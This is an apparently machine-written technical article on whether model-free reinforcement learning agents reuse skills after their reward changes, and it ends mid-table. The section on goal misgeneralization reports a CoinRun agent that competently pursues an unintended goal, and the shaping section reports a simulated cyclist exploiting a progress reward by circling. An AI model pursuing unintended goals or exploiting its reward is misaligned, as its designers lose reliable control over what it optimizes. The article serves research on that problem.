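# Transfer of skills learned under one reward to a new reward in model-free agents

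## Reward, value and policy in a model-free agent, and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. An agent trained this way on a video game or a robot task may also learn more general things, such as how to steer or how objects move when pushed. Transfer is the use of such earlier learning on a new task. Researchers can test how much an agent has learned beyond its original goal by changing the reward function while keeping the environment the same. Some of what the agent learned earlier may help it learn the new task faster, while the rest may be useless or slow it down.

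Model-free agents learn values or a policy directly from experience, without an explicit model of the environment. This makes transfer to a new reward harder. An agent with a model could keep it and plan again for the new reward, but a model-free agent has only the network weights and, in some algorithms, the stored experience from training under the old reward.

### The formal setting

A task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function is also called the dynamics. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) uses the textbook example of mountain car, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top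 of the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, the actions are forward, neutral and backward, and the reward is −1 on every step until the car arrives. The engine is too weak for a straight climb, so the car must first roll back up the opposite slope to gather speed. This skill could plausibly be useful under other rewards.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ maps each state to a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment:

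$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car three steps from the top has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A value function is the return that the agent can expect on average if it follows a policy $\pi$, either from a state or from a state and a first action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]$$

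The second of these obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

Most of the algorithms below turn this identity into a training target. The equation also shows why values depend on the reward. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) points out that $Q^{\pi}$ generally changes when either the rewards or the dynamics change. Even a change confined to a few states can alter values at distant states, because each value sums rewards over whole futures. A policy does not depend directly on the reward because it specifies actions without recording their value, so the same policy can be good under two quite different rewards.

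### What DQN, SAC and PPO learn and store

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns a value function and nothing else. One network takes in the last four frames of a game and outputs an estimate $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for every available action, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. Each step goes into a replay buffer as a transition $(s, a, r, s')$, and the buffer in that work held the most recent million frames. Training draws small random batches from the buffer and moves each estimate towards the target

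$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes a version in which the algorithm updates this copy at fixed intervals and freezes it in between, which stabilizes the target. DQN is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that its current policy would not choose. It has no separate policy network. Its policy is to choose the action with the highest estimated value, so disturbing the values immediately disturbs behavior. After training, DQN has a value network and a buffer of transitions that are still labeled with the old reward.

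Soft actor-critic (SAC), in the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). Its objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. At each state the actor earns $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The critic learns much as DQN does, from a replay buffer and towards a Bellman target, with the entropy bonus included. SAC in fact trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, since a single one tends to drift too high. The actor then minimizes

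$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

which pushes it towards actions that the critic rates highly, while it stays as random as it can afford to be. The reward $r$ does not appear in this formula. The actor learns about the reward only through the critic, so an out-of-date critic will steer even a skilled actor wrong. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add a component that is easy to overlook: most SAC implementations begin each task with a spell of uniformly random actions (10,000 steps in their set-up) to fill the buffer. SAC therefore offers four things to carry over or discard separately, namely the actor, the critic, the buffer and the policy that gathers the first data.

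Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a policy-gradient method: it adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more likely. "Well" means better than expected. A learned state-value function $V(s)$ supplies the expectation, and the advantage $\hat{A}$ is the amount by which the observed rewards beat it. In each round the agent collects a fresh batch of experience, makes several passes over it, and moves on to a new batch. To keep those passes from changing the policy too much, PPO maximizes

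$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once $\rho$ has moved more than 20% in the profitable direction, there is nothing further to gain from that action in that round. PPO keeps a policy and a value function but no long-term buffer. After a change of reward, the old experience survives only as far as it shaped the weights.

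The layers of all these networks also compute features, which are intermediate signals between the input and the output. In *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) divide transferable knowledge mainly into representations, which give the agent a better description of its state, and skills, which give it larger units of action. They also count exploratory policies and logged data as useful products of earlier training. Any of these might remain useful after the goal changes, even if the others do not.

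### Changes of reward, of dynamics and of observations

Experiments on transfer often change several things at once. Taylor and Stone's car illustrates the different kinds of change. Rewarding the agent according to its distance from the goal changes the reward function. Giving the car a stronger motor or altering the friction of the hill changes the dynamics. Letting the agent observe its velocity but no longer its position changes only the observations. Moving the finishing point changes where an episode ends. It also, in effect, changes the reward, because different behavior now scores well even though the rule "−1 per step until arrival" reads the same.

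Only a change of reward directly tests whether a skill learned for one goal can be used for another. If an agent does badly after its car gets a new motor, the old timing of the swing may be wrong for that motor, so the failure doesn't show whether the skill was tied to the old reward. If the camera angle changes, the network may fail to recognize situations it could otherwise handle. When only the reward changes, each action has the same effects as before, and everything the agent learned about those effects remains true. Any failure to use that learning must then come from how the agent encoded it or how the second round of training treats it. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) studies this case. It fixes every component of the MDP except the reward function and defines a task as a choice of reward. In one of its examples,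 food and water become more or less rewarding to an animal as its hunger and thirst change, but they stay in the same places.

Even this test does not completely isolate the change in reward, because a new reward leads the agent into parts of the environment it seldom visited before. This changes the mix of observations, even though the rule that generates them stays the same.

Tests that change only the reward are also rare. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies 55 environments by what varies within them: the reward, the dynamics, the observations or the starting states. Twenty vary the reward, but none varies the reward alone, whereas ten vary only observations and nine only states. According to the survey, this is because designers can easily redraw graphics or rearrange objects, but when they vary the reward they must also give the agent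 a way to tell which reward is in force. The survey lists the alternative modes of Atari games as varying dynamics, observations and state, and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, as varying reward and state. A failure to transfer on either benchmark could therefore have several causes, and further controls are needed to separate them.

### Measuring transfer

The zero-shot score, or jumpstart, is the agent's performance on a new task before any training on it. It is easy to obtain and works well when the dynamics or observations change but the goal stays the same. It is a poor measure of transfer when the reward changes, because an agent that receives no signal of the new goal keeps pursuing the old one. The score then measures how much the two goals overlap, and it can be low even when the agent has many reusable skills.

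A second measure is the score after a fixed amount of further training. Fine-tuning continues training a network from its old weights on a new task, and it is usually compared with training from scratch, which starts from random weights. Transfer is negative if fine-tuning scores lower or learns more slowly than training from scratch. The result depends on how much training the experimenter allows. Longer training can hide a real advantage because the slower learner may catch up, even if the other reached the same score in a tenth of the time.

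Forward transfer takes in the whole learning curve. Wołczyk and colleagues compute it from success rates, which run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{FT} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}$$

AUC is the area under the learning curve divided by the length of training, which is the average success rate during training. If an agent learning from scratch improves linearly from a success rate of 0 to 0.8, its AUC is 0.4. A fine-tuned agent that improves linearly from 0.2 to 0.9 has an AUC of 0.55, so FT = (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. A fine-tuned agent with perfect success from the first step would have an FT of 1, and one with an average success rate of 0.1 would have an FT of −0.5.

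FT can never exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1. On an easy task where an agent trained from scratch averages 0.9, a complete failure gives −9, and a few such tasks can greatly lower an average over many. FT also doesn't capture the shape of the learning curve. An agent that begins at 0.55 and never improves gets the same 0.25 as the one that climbs from 0.2 to 0.9, so the score doesn't distinguish a head start from later learning. Taylor and Stone conclude that no single metric fully describes the benefit of transfer and recommend reporting several.

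The choice of scratch baseline can matter more than the choice of metric. Suppose an agent trains for 10 million steps on an old reward and then for 1 million on a new one, where it reaches 60% success. An agent trained from scratch on the new reward reaches 40% after 1 million steps and 85% after 11 million. Transfer is positive when the agents are compared at equal new data (60% against 40%) but negative at equal total data (60% against 85%). Taylor and Stone call these the target task time and total time scenarios, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls them weak and strong transfer. Equal total data is the right comparison for an engineer deciding whether to train on the first task. Equal new data is the fairer test of whether skill survives a change of reward, because the first 10 million steps are already done. It is lenient, though, because it counts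 anything useful in the old weights as transfer, including basic visual features that almost any training would have produced.

### Goal misgeneralization and repair by further training

The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped competently past the obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Only the coin's placement had changed, not the reward rule or the dynamics. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent stops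 doing anything sensible.

An obvious repair is to keep training the agent, with levels or rewards that single out the intended goal. This assumes that training can redirect the agent's running and jumping toward the coin without having to teach those skills again. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason for caution about repairs that only make an agent more capable. If an agent plans with a model of the world and a separate, biased model of reward, better predictions make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. A model-free agent has no separate reward model for engineers to inspect and correct.

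Researchers define goal misgeneralization in two ways. Langosco and colleagues judge an agent by its present behavior, asking whether its path through the environment is more probable if it is optimizing some reward than if it is a "device" with no goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal. Their provisional test of capability is whether tuning can get the agent to perform the task well sooner than learning it from scratch would. Under this second definition, researchers have to test for positive transfer before they can apply the label. If an agent runs skilfully to the wrong place but takes as long as an untrained agent to learn to reach the right one, its failure is one of capability.

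### Two readings of failed transfer

Fine-tuning an agent on a new reward may do no better than training from scratch for two broad reasons. The goal-specific explanation is that what the agent learned serves only the old objective, so little of it can be reused. The optimization explanation is that the agent has reusable skill, but the second round of training fails to make use of it. The agent may forget the skill before it helps earn the new reward, or explore too poorly to find that reward. The network may also have lost plasticity, its ability to fit new targets. The two explanations imply different results in four kinds of experiment.

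One is a same-task control, in which the experimenter trains an agent on a task and then "transfers" it to the same task, keeping the weights and restarting everything else. Wołczyk and colleagues include such pairs in their grid of 100 combinations of ten robot tasks. If a change of goal blocks transfer, same-task transfer should be close to perfect. If the training procedure is at fault, an empty buffer, a fresh output layer or a phase of random actions can still do damage. Poor same-task transfer is therefore hard to blame on a difference in goals. Good same-task transfer is weaker evidence that goals are the obstacle, because an agent that can already reach the reward has no exploration problem to solve.

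Researchers often reset some or all of a network's weights to random values. If old weights are slowing the agent down, a reset should help whether the weights encode an obsolete goal or the network has lost plasticity, its ability to learn. An improvement after a reset therefore doesn't show which problem the agent had. Varying which layers are reset and which task the agent learns first can help separate the two. An obsolete goal should do harm mainly near the outputs that encode values and actions, and only when the reward has changed. If the network has lost plasticity, a reset should help even when the reward stays the same.

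Testing the agent on an unrelated second task better distinguishes these explanations. If its learning is merely specific to the first goal, it should learn an unrelated task about as fast as a fresh network and do worst when the new goal directly opposes the old one. If the network has lost plasticity, it should learn every later task slowly, whether or not the task is related to the first. An unrelated task also helps guard against false positives for skill transfer. If training on one task speeds up learning on another that requires none of the same skills, the benefit must come from something generic, such as better-scaled weights.

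The last experiment measures how quickly the agent relearns. If the agent still has the skill, an intervention that protects it or improves exploration should make performance under the new reward rise steeply, well ahead of an agent trained from scratch. If the agent has to build the skill again, its learning curve should look like that of an agent trained from scratch, however the experimenter changes the training procedure. Retraining on the old reward provides a further check: if performance had collapsed but recovers in a small fraction of the original training time, the weights had kept something that the agent's behavior no longer showed.

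Both readings can be right about the same agent, because each can apply to different components. A SAC critic trained on the old reward estimates returns under that reward, so its outputs must change when the reward does. The critic's earlier layers and the actor don't necessarily have to change.

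## What a change of reward does to learned values

A corridor example small enough to work out by hand shows how far the error from one changed reward spreads through an agent's values, and how a model-free agent corrects it.

### A corridor with two exits

An agent can step left or right along a row of five states, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Stepping left from state 1 exits the row with a reward of 4, and stepping right from state 5 exits it with a reward of 2. Every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each extra step before the left exit multiplies the discounted reward by 0.9, so the optimal values of states 1 to 5 are 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.916 and 2.624. Even in state 5, going left is worth more than the 2 from exiting right, so the best policy goes left everywhere.

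Now cut the left exit to 1 and leave the dynamics and observations alone. From state 1, the walk to the right exit is worth 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.312, which beats 1, so the best action becomes right in all five states. These are the optimal action values before and after the cut:

| State | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.24 | 1 | 1.312 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.916 | 1.181 | 1.458 |
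| 3 | 3.24 | 2.624 | 1.312 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 2.916 | 2.362 | 1.458 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.624 | 2 | 1.62 | 2 |

Changing one reward has made nine of the ten entries wrong. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an agent's model, which usually needs only a local correction after a local change.

The old table also contains almost no information about the right exit. That exit's reward appears in only one cell, however often the agent visited it during training, because each entry assumes the agent takes the best available actions afterwards. For example, "right" in state 4 has a value of 2.362, which comes from stepping to state 5, turning around and walking back to the left exit. Leaving by the right exit would have been worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the table doesn't record that value.

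Q-learning, the tabular algorithm that DQN approximates with a network, repairs the table one step at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracket is the prediction error, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose $\eta = 1$, every episode starts in state 3, and the agent always takes the highest-valued action, going right in a tie. In the first episode it walks left, as it always has, and receives 1 where it expected 4. The update corrects one entry, the value of "left" in state 1.

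In the second episode the agent walks left again. When it reaches state 1, "left" is worth 1, but "right" still has its old value of 3.24, from when the agent could step away and come back for a reward of 4. So the agent turns around. It wanders up and down the corridor for 27 steps in all, while the updates gradually discount the old values. It leaves by the right exit only after the value of "left" in state 5 has dropped below 2. The next two episodes take 11 and 9 steps, and in the fifth the agent goes straight to the right exit. Even then, state 2 still wrongly favors left, at 1.550 against 1.458, because the agent no longer goes there.

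An agent with a model could have corrected one reward after the first episode, planned again and gone right from then on. Slow correction is normal in model-free learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains that prediction errors start at the rewarded state and move gradually back to the states that lead to it. Old values in a table can delay the new policy, but Q-learning still reaches the best policy in the limit, given small enough learning rates and unlimited visits to every state and action.

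The corridor agent did not explore at all, and succeeded only because its old values were too high. If the left exit had stayed at 4 and the right exit had risen from 2 to 10, right would again be the best action everywhere. But the agent would keep going left forever, because each time it would receive exactly the 4 it predicted and have no error to learn from.

### Reward changes that leave the goal alone

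Some changes of reward make the learned values just as wrong without changing what the agent should do. The simplest is to multiply every reward by a positive constant. If the corridor's exits pay 40 and 20, every optimal value is ten times larger and the best policy still goes left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a much larger family of changes has this property. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

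$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Designers use it to give an agent hints on the way to a distant reward, for example by letting $\Phi$ rise as the agent gets closer. It leaves the best policy alone because the extra rewards cancel along any path. Over $n$ steps from state $s_0$ they add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

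If the potential is zero at the exits, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent's actions cannot change. The optimal action values become $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so the actions in each state keep the same order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the same shift for action values that include an entropy bonus, as SAC's do. Scaling up the rewards, however, makes SAC's best policy less random if the temperature stays fixed, because the rewards then count for more relative to the entropy bonus.

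Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other kind of change may alter the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. In the corridor, adding 1 to the reward for every step makes pacing back and forth forever worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Leaving by the left exit is worth only 5, so the best policy never leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

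The size of a critic's error is a poor guide to whether the goal has changed, as shaping shows. Let $\Phi$ be the corridor's original optimal values. After shaping, a step left gives zero reward and a step right gives a negative reward, so the true optimal value of every state is 0 and the agent should act exactly as before. A critic trained before the change is now wrong by 3.28 on average across the five states. This is twice the average error of 1.64 when the left exit dropped to 1, even though that change reversed the best action in every state.

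Performance can also drop when the goal stays the same. If both exit rewards are divided by ten, to 0.4 and 0.2, the best policy is still to go left. After one episode, though, the value of "left" in state 1 has fallen to 0.4 while "right" keeps its old value of 3.24, so the agent turns away from the correct exit. The drop comes entirely from having to relearn the values, but an experimenter who saw only the drop could easily blame a conflict between goals. A similar mismatch of scale can arise when an agent pretrains on an intrinsic reward and then trains on a task reward.

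Shaping is also closely connected to the values an agent starts with. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry of its table. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities under any rule that depends only on the differences between a state's action values, as most common rules do. An agent that starts from its old state values therefore learns as though it received a bonus for moving towards states that used to be good. The bonus can send it the wrong way for a while, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

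The starting values affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic tasks with a goal to find, an agent whose values start too high reaches the goal in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, whereas one whose values start too low can need exponential time. This is why the corridor agent recovered when an exit lost value and got stuck when an exit gained value. The proof covers values stored in a table. Wiewiora left for later analysis continuous states, where an agent needs an approximation such as a network.

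### Reward revaluation in animals and people

Long before deep reinforcement learning, psychologists changed rewards to find out what a learner knows. In a typical revaluation experiment, as Carvalho and colleagues describe it, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full, so that the food is less desirable, and gives it access to the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers food. A rat that connects the lever with food it no longer wants should press less. If pressing has become a habit, the rat should keep pressing, because nothing has lowered the value of the action itself. The experimenter withholds the food because even a habit would weaken if the rat pressed the lever and got food it didn't want.

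When the food they work for is devalued, rats press the lever less if their training was moderate, but tend to keep pressing if it was extensive. Daw and colleagues (2005) proposed that the brain has a model-based and a model-free controller and relies on whichever has the more certain estimates. In their account, long training makes the model-free values reliable, so the rat keeps pressing out of habit.

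Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people on a task resembling the corridor. Participants learned that one starting state led through an intermediate state to $10 and that another led to $1. They then practiced only the second half of each route, with the two payments swapped. Finally, they chose between the starting states. A purely model-free learner would still pick the old $10 route, because it never revisited the starting states and so never updated their values. People often switched correctly. They did better when the payments had been swapped than when the routes to them had changed instead. This fits successor representations, which store predictions of future states separately from reward.

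### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this design into a test for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, with the same rewards as the corridor. In Phase 1, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, and the agent trains until it has converged. In Phase 2, T1 pays only 1, but the agent starts each episode in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave except through T1. It can discover the new reward there and nothing else. In Phase 3 it trains in the whole environment under the new reward. The dynamics stay the same throughout, though the starting states differ between phases.

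The test measures how much training the agent needs in Phase 3 before it reliably goes to T2. The experimenters pause training at regular intervals and record the fraction $f_i$ of trial episodes that reach T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

$$\sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that works out the consequences of the new reward during Phase 2 scores 0. In a grid of 25 by 4 cells, van Seijen and colleagues found these regrets, in thousands of steps:

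| Method | No earlier training | After Phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) (model-free) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Sarsa(λ), states doubled by an irrelevant variable | 56.80 | 26.30 |
| Learned model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| Learned model with full planning, states multiplied by five | 32.98 | 0 |

Sarsa(λ) resembles Q-learning, but it learns from the actions the agent actually takes and passes each error back over many earlier steps at once. The full planners adapted immediately, even with a needlessly large set of states. The model-free methods had to relearn, but they needed only about half as much training as they did without the earlier phases. This is weak evidence of reusable skill, although it looks like positive transfer, because the untrained agents started with a value of 4 in every table entry and had a great deal to unlearn.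 Van Seijen and colleagues warn that the starting values affect this comparison.

They also tested MuZero, a deep model-based system that had set records on Atari games, on a version of the mountain car task with a second exit at the bottom of the valley. Its best regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa(λ), so it adapted faster but still had to relearn. PlaNet, which plans with a model learned from images, could not solve the task, so it received no score.

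Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it reaches near-optimal returns from anywhere in the environment during Phase 2, while training only in the zone around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a related system that trains its policy inside its learned model, on controlling a two-jointed arm from images. Both failed, DreamerV2 because it mispredicted rewards. With all its old experience in the replay buffer, it kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change of phase and refilled it with random episodes, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

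Even in small grids, some agents with a model failed to adapt. One method failed because it updated only the value of the state it was in, much like the corridor agent. Another failed because its model predicted two steps ahead under the agent's own policy, so its predictions still depended on the old goal. These agents mostly wandered back and forth and earned about 0, while Sarsa(λ) walked straight to the devalued exit and earned 1. An agent can therefore earn a higher return than others after a change of reward without having adapted at all.

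On a mountain car version, Wan and colleagues passed with a linear model-based method, a modified form of Dyna, which uses a learned model to generate extra practice for the value function. Their neural-network version failed because of the same conflict between stale data and forgetting. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) resolved that conflict with a buffer that, when a new transition arrives and its neighborhood is full, deletes the oldest transition from nearby states instead of the oldest overall. This soon removes outdated data about T1 and keeps valid data about T2. A neural Dyna agent, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all passed with this buffer. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the two targets moved from one episode to the next.

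Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the change harder in two later variants. In LoCA1 they added noise to the rewards, and in LoCA2 they also made the zone around T1 slippery in Phase 2, which changed the dynamics as well as the reward. They gave agents separate model components for different regions, so that training could revise the model of one region without disturbing the others. These agents adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer on the original test and both variants.

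A tabular model-free agent cannot pass Phase 2 because no update reaches the states outside the zone, so its failure confirms that it has no model but doesn't show how quickly it could relearn. The original Phase 3 is closer to fine-tuning. Wan and colleagues stopped using it to measure model-based behavior because good representations and good exploration also speed up learning in that phase, but researchers studying transfer in model-free agents want to measure those effects. LoCA is also narrow. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the test uses separate episodes and one small change of reward, so passing it does not establish a general ability to revise outdated knowledge.

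### What a network could keep

The corridor table holds ten separate numbers, and correcting one does nothing for the others until the agent revisits them. A neural network computes all its values from shared features, and some of those could remain useful under any reward. Suppose that a network had learned two features in state $i$: $0.9^{\,i-1}$, which reflects the distance to the left exit, and $0.9^{\,5-i}$, which reflects the distance to the right exit. The values of walking straight to each exit are then

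$$4 \times 0.9^{\,i-1} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 0.9^{\,5-i}$$

When the left exit drops to 1, the network needs to change one weight, from 4 to 1. A single visit to the left exit could be enough to correct it, and the agent would then go right from all five states. With images as input, the corresponding features might be the agent's position, the location of a target or the angle of a robot's joint.

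The LoCA experiments offer some support for this idea. In the grid, an irrelevant variable nearly doubled the regret of Sarsa(λ). Van Seijen and colleagues treat the learner without that variable as one that has already learned to ignore it, so on their reading a good representation saves nearly half the relearning. After the change of reward, one design by Alver and colleagues freezes the layers that encode the image and predict what happens next, and retrains only a small output that predicts reward near T1. This was enough for the model to support the new policy. However, those layers had been trained to predict observations as well as rewards, which encouraged a representation of the whole scene.

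A model-free critic gets no such training. Under the corridor's original rewards, nine of the ten action values depend only on the distance to the left exit. A network could fit those nine almost perfectly without representing the distance to the right exit, which is the feature it needs most when the left exit loses its value. Shared features can also spread errors, because a weight update that corrects the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others, including those that were still correct.

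## Fine-tuning deep Q-networks across Atari game variants

If a network's features stay useful after its values go out of date, fine-tuning should beat training from scratch on a similar task. Researchers have often tested this by training DQN or one of its successors on one version of an Atari game and then fine-tuning it on another. Most of these experiments keep the goal of the game the same, so they provide little direct evidence about a change of reward. They serve as a looser version of the same-task control. When transfer fails in them, the cause must be something other than a new goal, such as unfamiliar images or a damaging training procedure.

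### What the variants change

Many cartridges for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, held several versions of a game. Players used one switch on the console to select the mode and another to set the difficulty. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, has supported both switches since 2018. It offers 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across 48 games, according to *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018). The designers wrote these variants to entertain people, so experimenters could not have designed them to favor a particular algorithm. The variants of a game are also similar to one another because the console had very little memory.

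Four games appear in most of the experiments. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Hero a rescuer works through a cave system to reach a trapped miner. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In Space Invaders a cannon shoots at descending aliens. Their variants change the following things:

| Game | Modification | What changes |
|---|---|---|
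| Freeway | Denser, faster or irregular traffic; a longer setback after a collision | Dynamics, plus new vehicle images in some modes |
| Hero | The game starts at a later level | Starting states, with new rooms and enemies |
| Breakout | Invisible bricks | Observations |
| Breakout | A narrower paddle; a ball that the player can steer or catch | Dynamics, plus the paddle's appearance |
| Breakout | Timed Breakout; Breakthru | Scoring rules, plus the display or the ball's behavior |
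| Space Invaders | Invisible aliens | Observations |
| Space Invaders | Moving shields; faster or zigzagging bombs; a wider cannon | Dynamics, plus the look of the shields and cannon |

Breakout's scoring rules come closest to a change of reward. In the default game, the player tries to clear two walls with five balls. In Timed Breakout, as Rusu and colleagues describe it, the player must clear one wall as fast as possible, using any number of balls. The ball and bricks behave as before, but the screen shows a clock instead of the score. In Breakthru, the ball passes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them, so the dynamics change as well. The player does well in all three variants by knocking out bricks, so the old and new goals are largely the same.

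Rusu and colleagues clip every reward to between −1 and 1 before training, a common practice with Atari agents. An agent trained this way would receive the same rewards in a variant that changed only how many points each brick was worth.

None of these variants requires the agent to do something that its old reward discouraged, so positive transfer between them doesn't show that skills would transfer after a real change of goal.

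### The old policy on a new variant

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of each of the four games for 50 million frames, or 10 million actions at five frames per action. They then tested the policies, with no further training, on nine other variants and averaged the scores over five training runs.

In eight of the nine variants, the old policy scored lower than a fresh agent trained on the variant for 50 million frames. In the ninth, a hard version of Freeway, both scored close to zero. Freeway's mode 4 looks exactly like the default game and differs only in that some cars speed up and slow down, yet the old policy made 15.8 crossings there, compared with the fresh agent's 29.9. In mode 1, which has faster, denser traffic and adds buses, the old policy averaged 0.2 crossings, while repeating one action throughout the game earns 5.0. DQN had therefore not learned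 from the default game a general rule of going up while avoiding cars.

The Freeway results also resembled overfitting in supervised learning. The researchers saved the network every 500,000 frames and tested each copy on the other variants. As training on the default game continued, scores in mode 1 rose and then fell, while scores in mode 4 leveled off. The other three games showed no comparable peak. Every Freeway variant had the same reward, so the drop reflected a reduced ability to cope with other traffic. An agent can therefore become highly specialized without its skill being tied to a particular goal.

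In Hero, an agent trained in the default mode could reach level 3 or 4. Mode 1 starts at level 5, which adds very few new mechanics, but the agent scored 82 there, while an agent trained in mode 1 scored 1,425. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the default agent had memorized routes through the early levels.

### Fine-tuning with and without regularization

A poor zero-shot score says nothing about how fast an agent can relearn. Farebrother and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the whole network on each variant for another 50 million frames. They did this for ordinary agents and for agents that had trained on the default game with regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They used two common forms. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training, here 5% in the convolutional layers, which process the image, and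 10% in the next layer. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the DQN loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DQN}} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

These are the average scores:

| Variant | Scratch, 50M frames | Scratch, 100M frames | Fine-tuned, 50M | Regularized, then fine-tuned, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, mode 1, harder | 0.0 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
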